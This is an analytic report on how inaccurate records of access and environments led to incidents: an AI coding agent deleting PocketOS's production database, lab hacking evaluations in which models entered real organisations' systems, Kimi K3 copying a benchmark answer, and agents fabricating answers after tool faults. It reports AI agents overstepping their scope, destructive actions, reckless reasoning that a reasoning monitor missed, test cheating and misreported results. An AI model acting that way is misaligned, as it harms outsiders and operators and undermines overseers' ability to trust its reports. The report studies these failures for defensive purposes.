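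Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, and that Crane shared the news on 27 April. Railway also added new guardrails and broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. Crane wrote his much-quoted account before any of this, when he believed three months of data might be gone for good.

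Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Railway's interface deleted a live volume without asking for confirmation, and it offered no way to limit a token to one task. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits. This is persuasive, because an agent can't delete data using a token without that permission, whatever its reason for trying.

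Crane's account is less convincing about PocketOS's own part. The company had left a working token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. If he is right, an accurate record of the token's permissions would have prevented the deletion.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and it may not match the process that produced the action. If the explanation is accurate, the agent made much the same mistake as Crane, since both assumed that the access was narrower than it was.

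### How company agents differ from intruders

The time available to respond varied enormously between the cases.

| Case | Time from first misuse to discovery | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | May to late July | Traffic inspection that resumed after a long lapse |
| Cloudflare | 9 days | An automated alert about administrator rights |
| Microsoft | 6 to 7 weeks | A review of email logs |
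| AWS | Not published | Presumably the outage |
| PocketOS | 10 minutes at most | The missing data |

Finding forgotten access takes an intruder skill and time. At Cloudflare, the intruder spent days reading about how the network worked and had not yet got into it when staff intervened. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled people limits the number of attacks, while vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The threat of prison also deters some potential attackers. An organisation can therefore keep a forgotten account for years without consequences because nobody capable of misusing it has looked for it.

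A company's own agent starts inside the network, and its job may include reading files and trying connections. The threat of prison does not deter it. The PocketOS agent looked for a token to finish an ordinary task, and it needed neither a hostile motive nor a break-in to do so.

Agents also get many more opportunities to do damage with access that nobody knew they had. At a hypothetical rate of one such incident per 10,000 tasks, a company whose agents carry out 500 tasks a day would expect one about every 20 days.

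The speed of an incident affects which defences are useful. At Cloudflare, the intruder was still exploring when the alert came, so disabling the account within 35 minutes was fast enough. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which is too fast for any security team to stop, and an alert would have arrived after the data had gone. Delaying the deletion by 48 hours would have given staff time to cancel it.

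An AI agent that uses forgotten access may not trigger an alert, since it has a valid credential and connects from inside the trusted network. Microsoft recommends alerts for sign-ins from unfamiliar devices and locations, but these are much more likely to catch an outsider than an agent. Outsiders can also go undetected, as the intruder at Cloudflare did, using valid credentials for nine days without triggering an alert.

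In some respects, an agent that makes an honest mistake is easier to deal with than an intruder. Unlike the intruder at Microsoft, it does not disguise where its traffic comes from, and it may be able to give its operator a full record of its actions. Cloudflare had to rebuild its whole network because it could not rule out that someone had left a hidden way back in, whereas PocketOS mainly had to recover its data. This advantage would disappear if an agent concealed its actions.

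The two agent cases also caused far less harm than the three breaches, but this difference means little because both agent cases involved deletion, which people notice quickly. If an agent used a stale permission to copy customer records into the wrong report, every system would keep running and the company might never find out. Even including incidents from AI laboratories' own tests, the public record probably overrepresents obvious failures.

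Intruders may also become more like agents. Murphy and Stone expect AI to do much of the work that has required skilled people, which would make attacks cheaper and expose organisations that few attackers currently target. Forgotten access that has been safe only because nobody had time to look for it would then be much less safe.

### Harmless omissions and ignored records

Companies rarely report forgotten accounts that caused no trouble, so a collection of incidents can't show how often omissions are harmless. Microsoft removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and hundreds of thousands of unused applications in response to security concerns that included one intrusion through an old test account. Most of these tenants and applications had presumably never caused any harm, but the proportion is unknown because Microsoft has not said how many had access to anything important, or whether it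 checked them all for misuse. Even among the four credentials that Cloudflare missed, one gave access only to an environment with nothing sensitive in it.

Case reports also can't establish that an accurate inventory would have changed what people did. The evidence that it would have is strongest for Equifax, where staff were looking for systems with the flaw and would probably have fixed the website if they had found it.

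The case for blaming an inaccurate inventory is weaker at Microsoft. The company had better standards for new tenants but had not applied them to all its old ones. Its promise to do so despite the disruption suggests that it had held back partly to avoid that disruption. A complete inventory might have correctly listed the old test application and its access for years while the team responsible put off dealing with them. The long delays that Orca found in closing permission alerts suggest that such postponement is common.

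Railway's documentation accurately described one of PocketOS's two problems. It stated that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, but PocketOS had gone on relying on those backups. Crane quotes the statement in his post and describes it as buried.

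## AI test environments wrongly believed to be offline

At Amazon and PocketOS, an AI agent had more access than its operators expected. In 2026, several AI laboratories discovered the same problem in their own safety tests. They had been testing how well their models could hack in environments they believed were offline, but some had internet access, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

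Laboratories test a model's hacking ability before release to find out how much damage it could do in the wrong hands. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The laboratory switches off the filters that normally stop the model from hacking so that it can measure the model's full ability. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Wrongly believing that an environment is offline is therefore unusually dangerous, because a route to the internet stays open while removing other protections seems safe.

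### How Anthropic found the open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident involved a previously unknown software flaw, not an inventory error. After the disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July. These are logs of what a model wrote and did in each run. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

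The incidents involved six runs and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Four of the runs, all by Opus 4.7, affected the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April. In every case, Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI laboratories, had built the environments, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the environments were online.

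Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, the model had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

The open connection went unnoticed for about three months, even though every run left a transcript. Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have helped. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The connection was presumably much easier to find than the harmful runs, because it would have been open in every run of an affected environment, whether or not the model used it. Trying once to reach an outside website from inside the environment could have revealed it.

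A wrong inventory usually misleads only the people who set up the controls, but Anthropic also mistakenly told the agents that they were offline. This later made it hard to decide how much the models were to blame.

### The runs missing from the first review

Anthropic's first review also used an incomplete inventory. It covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find them. In September, the company reported that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which it had identified in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undetected for about seven months.

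Anthropic checked 141,006 runs, but its list of runs was incomplete. It says it chose a quicker method so that it could disclose the incidents soon. That was reasonable, since the affected organisations needed to know, but it made the first public count too low.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and sub-agent logs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search resembled a floor-to-book audit because it started from traces of what the models had done rather than from a list of environments thought to be online. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

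The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of it. A search that missed three in ten such incidents would still have about a 24% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about the four when it broadened the search, so they were not a blind test. The result does not rule out milder incidents.

### Irregular's explanation

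Irregular confirmed in its August 2026 post *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally made internet access available. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also cited time pressure, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models.

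Anthropic attributes the error to both a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration. Irregular allows controlled internet access in some tests because real attackers use the internet. An engineer there might therefore find nothing odd about an online environment unless they had a record that this test was supposed to be offline. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions and agreeing them with its customers. This suggests that the two companies lacked a reliable shared record, much as the administrators and security staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had each relied on the other to read the logs.

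Irregular also wrongly believed that no real organisation used the name of the company it had invented for the models to target. It normally checks whether such names are in use, but it missed a little-known website with a matching address. Some models treated this real website as the target, although their instructions gave the internal addresses where the simulated target was supposed to be. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation.

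Either mistake would have done less harm without the other. If the environment had been offline, the matching name could not have led a model to the real website. A unique name would have given the models one less reason to attack an outsider even with internet access, although some might still have done so. Irregular points out that a name can also become unsafe after a test is built, because people keep registering new web addresses. The company's list of fictional names can therefore go out of date.

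The matching name explains only part of what Anthropic found. Irregular says the issue originated from "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's focus on the incident with the matching name may partly explain the difference. Anthropic's account seems more reliable on this point because it describes three distinct exercises, only one of which involved a matching name. If the fault affected several scenarios, correcting one would have left the others online.

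Irregular also explains that its monitoring missed the problem because hacking tests fill the logs with suspicious activity. The model is supposed to attack something, so ordinary security tools flag legitimate behaviour. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. To recognise the few dangerous actions, a monitor needs an accurate list of the systems that belong to the test. A connection to any other system should then stand out, even when the attack itself looks normal.

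### The same supplier at other laboratories

Irregular tested models for several laboratories, so its mistake affected more than Anthropic. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access, and one entered a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a model it had not yet released, had entered an outside organisation's systems during a test in early July. The model accessed information and changed a website's database, EconoTimes reports, and Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment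 issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

Google later confirmed that one of its Gemini models had reached systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to EconoTimes's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

| Laboratory | Models | When the tests ran | How the incidents came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | January 2026 and from April | Anthropic's reviews of its transcripts |
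| Google | A Gemini model | May 2026 | A *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July 2026 | Meta's statement of 5 August |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | Irregular's notice of 29 July |

Any of the four competing laboratories could have noticed the fault and warned the rest, but all of them relied on the same supplier to isolate the tests. Several of the incidents, and perhaps all, came from that supplier's error, so they are not four independent signs of how often laboratories lose track of their connections.

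A laboratory is still responsible when it relies on a supplier. On 7 August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, questioning the company's containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising tests with fewer safeguards. Meta could reasonably reply that Irregular had made the mistake, but Meta had chosen to run a model with reduced safeguards in an environment that another company controlled, and it could have required proof that the environment was offline. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible, which is probably the safer policy for any customer.

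An inaccurate inventory does not explain what happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI also acted against outsiders. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and a partly open sandbox

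In an unrelated case from August, a sandbox that appeared closed was only partly closed. Frontier Security, a testing company, gave a hacking exercise to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Frontier Security ran the exercise with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework for testing AI models. It had not intentionally enabled internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, but the environment allowed some outgoing traffic, including connections to GitHub, where the exercise's solution was available. The model copied the solution instead of solving the exercise.

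Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* reports that the sandbox blocked most other websites. A partial block like this can be harder to notice than a completely open connection, because a tester who tried one or two ordinary websites would probably have failed to reach them and might have recorded the environment as offline. A convincing test of isolation has to cover exceptions to the block as well as typical addresses.

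Frontier Security and the institute disagreed about who was responsible for the open connection. Frontier Security called it a sandbox leak. The institute called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure Inspect to suit their needs, for which it publishes detailed guidance. The institute's argument is good if its guidance was clear, because users of a general testing tool want different connections. But a user who sees most websites blocked could easily conclude that the tool blocks everything by default. Both positions are consistent with an inventory error at Frontier Security, which believed its environment had no internet access when it had some.

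Kimi K3 took a published answer and did not enter anyone's private systems, so the case was far less serious than the incidents at Irregular, but it did compromise the test result. The Next Web (2026) observes that a high score obtained this way measures the sandbox's flaws, not the model's skill. A laboratory that relied on such a score could choose the wrong safeguards for the model. If nobody had examined how Kimi K3 got the answer, the inaccurate record of the test environment would have led to an inaccurate record of the model's ability.

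### The dispute over the cause

Axios corrected its early report on the Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to say that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". They used a connection that was already open. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software and set-up around the model. It argued that the models had been given a false description of their situation and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

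By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

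The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, whose run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model described the evidence as simulated after 72% of its actions, did not address the question after 27%, and clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1%.

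This comparison does not separate biased reasoning from trust in false information. The fresh copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that the model was offline. A model that trusted this statement would have reason to interpret the same output differently. Some of the gap between 79% and 1% may therefore come from the inventory error, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

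Another experiment provides better evidence because it tested whether the model's beliefs affected its actions. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, then reran the model from there many times. When the edit added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%. If the model had acted only because it misunderstood its situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have greatly reduced how often it did so.

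An explicit correction made a large difference, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system on the other end was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 did not continue with the original plan in any of the replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. The model had ignored hints that its instructions were wrong, but it mostly acted on a plain statement. An accurate description of the environment might well have prevented the harm, even with the same model.

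Anthropic also tested reminders about which systems the model was allowed to touch. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion in July that clear instructions about the test's scope would probably have kept the models off the internet, because an instruction at the start of a run might lose much of its effect over hundreds of actions. However, the replays began when the model was already pursuing its plan, and an instruction at the start might have stopped it from forming the plan.

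The other models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the test network. In effect, the model treated the open connection as evidence of permission, which would have been sound if the environment had contained only what its builders intended. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

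The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised the mistake and stopped its attack at once. In July, Anthropic cited this as a sign that newer models might behave better. The September experiments suggested that the model's decision to stop was more likely luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

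The builders may also have wrongly assumed that a model could complete the exercise inside the test network. In two of the first three incidents, the model turned to outside systems after having trouble reaching the simulated target. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A model told to keep trying is most likely to find an unlisted connection when the listed ones do not lead to the target.

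### Why both explanations can be true

Anthropic criticized the models' behavior but still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These views are consistent because harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it against an outsider. No model could have reached a real company from an offline environment. In the environments that were online, most runs caused no known harm to outsiders, and a more careful model would have stopped in the runs that did.

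The incidents count as inventory errors because Anthropic and Irregular would presumably have closed the connection if they had known about it. But as at Equifax, measures other than an accurate record could also have prevented the harm.

The number of harmful incidents depends on both how often test environments are mistakenly online and how often the model takes harmful actions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. As a rough estimate, a laboratory that ran 1,000 such tests with 1% of the environments mistakenly online should expect about eight harmful incidents with Mythos 5 and three with a newer model. Reducing connection errors to 0.1% would lower the expected number to about 0.8 even with Mythos 5, and to 0.3 with a newer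 model.

These figures exaggerate the danger of ordinary tests, because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke the behaviour. The models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the results predict behaviour on the real internet.

The explanations still have different practical consequences. A laboratory that blamed only the connection would repair that environment, but could then put an equally reckless model into another with an undiscovered fault. If it blamed only the models, it might leave the faulty environment in place and depend on training that has so far reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Irregular leans towards the first view, saying that the incident with the matching name reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model. But Anthropic found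 that Mythos 5 performed unusually badly in related tests, which is a reason to doubt that this holds for all the incidents.

The false belief could also have undermined monitoring. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied in depth but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Such a monitor shares the model's mistake, just as two controls built from the same inventory share its omissions. Anthropic found that monitors able to block actions as they happen did better.

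Both companies have an interest in how outsiders assign blame, because Anthropic sells the models and Irregular sells the tests. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible than its July one, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because the revision reflects badly on the company's own products. But Anthropic was still investigating itself, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results.

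METR has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR broad access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. By early December 2026, METR had not published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a relatively lightweight review based solely on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, and is not the result of this investigation.

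## Experiments on detecting and repairing drift

The AI laboratories did not learn that their test environments were connected to the internet until models had entered other organisations' systems. Several research groups have tested whether software, including AI agents, can find and correct a wrong record sooner. Much of this work concerns infrastructure as code, because its files are a precise record that researchers can compare with what is running in the cloud.

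### How Terraform detects and misses drift

Terraform's state file connects a team's configuration files with the live cloud by listing the resources Terraform manages and their last known settings. Before proposing a change, Terraform refreshes the recorded settings of each resource in the file and compares them with the configuration. It doesn't look for resources outside the file. *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, explains that this is deliberate, because Terraform has to coexist with other tools and with resources that people create by hand.

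Suppose the files describe one server, A, which accepts connections only from the office. An engineer uses the cloud provider's website to open A to the whole internet and creates a second server, B, that is equally open. On its next run, Terraform looks up A, finds the changed setting and proposes to reverse it. It doesn't look up B, because B appears in neither the files nor the state file. Once the engineer accepts the proposal, Terraform will report no differences, although B is still open.

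Terraform can also detect a change without showing its effect. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the user creates a set of firewall rules by hand and attaches it to a managed server in place of the original set. The new rules admit traffic from any address on one port. Terraform reports that the server's rule set has changed and prints the old and new identifiers, but not the port or the addresses allowed to use it, because the new set is not in the state file. If someone later opened more ports in that set, the report would look the same.

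The tutorial then shows that an ordinary run would undo the change. A "refresh-only" run copies the new identifier into the state file but leaves the configuration unchanged, so a later ordinary run would still try to undo the change. To keep the new rules, the user has to add them to the configuration and import them into the state file.

Teams can set Terraform to ignore differences in a chosen attribute, which is useful if another program is supposed to change it. HashiCorp's older guide shows that Terraform then reports "Infrastructure is up-to-date" even though the server differs from Terraform's configuration file.

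Newer versions of Terraform can search for resources that it doesn't manage, but only if the user specifies what to look for. The example query in HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* searches one region for running servers whose "ManagedBy" label reads "unmanaged", and it finds six. Someone who has forgotten a server is unlikely to have given it that label. When HashiCorp published the article, the search covered only some types of AWS resource. Each query also returns at most 100 results unless the user raises the limit, according to HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk*. An empty result is therefore good evidence only for the types, regions and labels in the query.

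### NSync: repairing the record from a log of changes

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system of AI agents that starts from the cloud's own log of changes instead of Terraform's state file. The log includes every change to a cloud resource, whether someone made it with Terraform, a script or the provider's website, so it would include the creation of server B. NSync works in four steps:

1. **Read the log.** NSync discards requests that only read information and keeps the final success of any request that software repeated. In the largest test project, an average of about 3,700 logged events contained only 8 that changed anything.
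2. **Infer what the engineer intended.** A language model labels each remaining event as a creation, deletion, update, attachment or detachment. Fixed rules then combine the events for each resource. If someone attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, NSync keeps one attachment.
3. **Write a correction.** An AI agent edits the configuration files to match the changed cloud. It can consult notes from earlier successful repairs to the same project.
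4. **Check the correction without touching the live system.** A read-only tool lists the differences that remain between the edited files and the cloud. The agent also reviews its own edits, and continues until it is satisfied.

The second step removes temporary connections from the result, since an attachment and a later detachment cancel out. This is right for a record of what exists now, but a team investigating what an agent could reach on an earlier date would still need the original log.

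To test NSync, Yang and colleagues injected 372 drifts into five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. Most of the drifts came from AWS maintenance procedures, such as switching on monitoring for a server. A language model wrote each drift as an altered copy of the configuration, and the researchers deployed it from a separate workspace, which left the original files out of date. A repair counted as correct if Terraform, comparing the repaired files with the altered copy, proposed nothing except importing the new resources.

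The experiments compared NSync with a general-purpose agent that had the same log and could edit files and run commands. All the systems used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

| System | Correct on the first attempt | Correct within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without notes from past repairs | 76% | 95% |
| NSync with notes from past repairs | 80% | 97% |

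The 97% figure includes every drift for which at least one of three attempts was correct, and the researchers needed the answer key to identify the correct attempt. A company has no answer key, so the 80% figure is a better guide to what it could expect. At that rate, about one repair in five would leave the record wrong unless somebody caught the mistake.

Allowing three attempts also raised the general agent's success from 49% to only 71%, compared with the 87% expected if failures were independent. Some drifts must be so hard that the agent fails on them nearly every time. The notes from past repairs made a modest difference, and in one of the five projects first-attempt success was lower with them (65%) than without them (70%).

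The read-only comparison tool contributed much more. In one project, removing it cut NSync's success within three attempts from 98% to 60%. The general agent had to rely on Terraform's standard plan, which takes the configuration as correct and lists changes that would undo any differences from it. The agent sometimes concluded from this plan that it should reverse the engineer's change.

The log avoids Terraform's blind spot but has others. It covers only the accounts and the period for which the company has logs, so it won't show a server that someone created before logging began. It also doesn't record what happens inside a machine, such as someone installing a new program.

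### How a repair can make an unsafe change look approved

In this test, reversing an engineer's change always counted as a failure. NSync's comparison tool treats every change it detects as one that belongs in the configuration. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes should be reversed instead, and they leave identifying those changes to future work. The success rates therefore measure how faithfully NSync copies the cloud's state into the configuration files, not how often the resulting files describe what the organisation wants.

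For server A, the files allow connections only from the office, while the live server accepts them from anywhere. That mismatch may be the only warning that something is wrong. If NSync copies the live setting into the files, Terraform will no longer report a difference. An engineer who reads the files a year later will probably assume that a colleague decided to open the server to the internet. If a security analyst closes the opening by hand, the next Terraform run will propose to reopen it.

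The consequences could be worse if an AI agent made the change. Suppose an agent gives a service account an extra permission to finish a task. Reconciliation would then add the permission to the organisation's record of its intended configuration, and an auditor who compared that record with the cloud would find no discrepancy.

The obvious safeguard is to review each correction before accepting it, and this suits NSync well because its corrections are ordinary text edits. The reviewer has to check both whether the edit describes the setting accurately and whether the setting should exist, because an edit can accurately describe an unsafe setting.

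HashiCorp's bulk import tool can check newly found resources against an organisation's policies before anyone imports them. This early check doesn't block the import, and missing details can leave its result undecided. HashiCorp's hosted service evaluates the policies again when the user imports the resources into the same workspace, so an organisation that enforces its policies there can still block an unsafe import.

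An AI-written correction may also look right but be wrong. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a framework for verifying such repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to fix a misconfiguration with a valid edit that stopped a resource from receiving a public internet address. The edit looked like a security improvement, but the fault was in a different setting.

Automatically reversing every change would be no safer, because it could remove an emergency block on an agent's access. People therefore have to judge at least some changes individually, and a long list of trivial ones makes that harder. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested tfdrift, a tool that ranks differences by their likely effect on security. Of 62 changes injected into an AWS test environment, 8 affected security. Showing only changes in the two highest ranks cut the list to 17 and kept 7 of those 8, or 88% (the paper gives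 94%). tfdrift works from Terraform's plan, which had listed all 62 changes. The ranking can help a reviewer notice the change to server A, but server B would not be on the list.

### RIVA: confirming each fact by two routes

Even a checker that looks at the running system depends on its tools. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable by looking up its address in a list and pinging it. That list is itself an inventory and can be out of date. If the network has since given the address to another machine, the ping succeeds and an agent reports that a server it never contacted is healthy.

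RIVA divides the work between two AI agents. One goes through the properties the system should have, and the other devises and runs commands to test them. The first agent must have results from two different tools before it reaches a conclusion about a property. For example, the agents might read a program's log through the standard tool and then open the log file directly on the machine.

Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark of cloud applications with deliberately introduced faults. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or diagnose its cause. In some runs, the tool for reading either logs or performance metrics returned nothing, without an error. All the systems used the model gpt-oss-120b.

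| System | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one route required | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two routes required | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three routes required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the two kinds of faulty tool, the average success rate rose from 27.3% with the single agent to 50.0% with RIVA. With working tools, it rose from 28.0% to 43.8%.

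These results are weaker evidence about faulty tools than they first appear. The faults barely lowered the single agent's average, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones. Abuzakuk and colleagues noticed a similar effect in some of the single agent's results, and suggest that the agent benefited from losing the long, distracting logs and having to concentrate on the metrics. The faults did more damage when the task was to locate a problem, cutting RIVA's success rate from 40% to 20%.

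When the tools worked, RIVA's improvement over the single agent seems to have come from requiring a second route. In Abuzakuk and colleagues' own table, RIVA did no better than the single agent when it had two agents but required only one route. They instead credit most of the improvement to the division of labour between the two agents. The benchmark is small and they ran each task only five times, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

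Requiring three routes reduced success to zero because the benchmark didn't offer enough different ways to check the same thing. The agents usually kept looking for a third route until they ran out of steps. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest letting the system continue with lower confidence when it can't find one.

As with layered controls, a second check helps only if it can fail for different reasons from the first. One of the paper's examples is checking that a server is reachable by pinging it and then sending it a message. If both tools take the address from the same outdated list, both will reach the wrong machine and their results will appear to confirm each other. To check for unlisted servers, a team would do better to compare the cloud's change log with the provider's bill than to query Terraform's state file in two different ways.

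### How agents respond to incomplete data

Later experiments support RIVA's premise that agents trust faulty tools too readily. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced a tool fault into each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact.

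The type of fault explained more of the variation than the choice of model. When a tool refused permission, the agents made up an answer in 15% of runs and reported the failure or gave no result in 78%. When it returned part of the data as if the request had succeeded, they gave a false answer in 38%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent that received half an inventory could just as confidently report that every server had an owner, even if some of the missing servers had none.

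Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast when they tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if it was unsupported or gave an invented excuse, such as a non-existent policy against sharing the information. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but 45% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the requested value. The rate was only 8% for empty results, the fault in the RIVA experiment, so RIVA may have faced one of the easier faults to recognise.

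The two studies seem to disagree about truncated data. Kaynar and colleagues found it the most misleading fault, but Sethi and colleagues found that it led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases. This is probably because the second study cut off the response before the requested value, so the data was visibly incomplete, while in the first study the remaining rows looked like a complete answer. An inventory that omits a server is more like the first case, because the omission leaves no blank row.

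Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding a sentence that required the model to state whether it had retrieved the data before answering. This probably works less well when the model has no reason to suspect a failure. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model and automatic checks to monitor the agent, and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. One check recalculates totals from the rows that the agent retrieved, so it can catch an arithmetic mistake but not a missing row.

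### Trials with newer models

The models in the NSync and RIVA experiments are now well behind the best available. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of newer models and agent software on 12 infrastructure tasks, including several that involved drift. Claude Fable 5, the most successful, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, compared with 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent software. NSync would therefore probably make fewer mistakes with a current model, but it would still miss any server that is absent from the log.

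Across all 18 combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked after the repair and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, although those came from just two tasks.

One of the two tasks reproduced an incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, which gave it a new identity key, but the central registry still held the old one. Some agents trusted the registry's misleading "approved" status for the server and stopped without comparing the keys. Others got the service working again but left the incident marked as open, which gave the next person an outdated record. Only 1 of the task's 54 cleanup checks passed.

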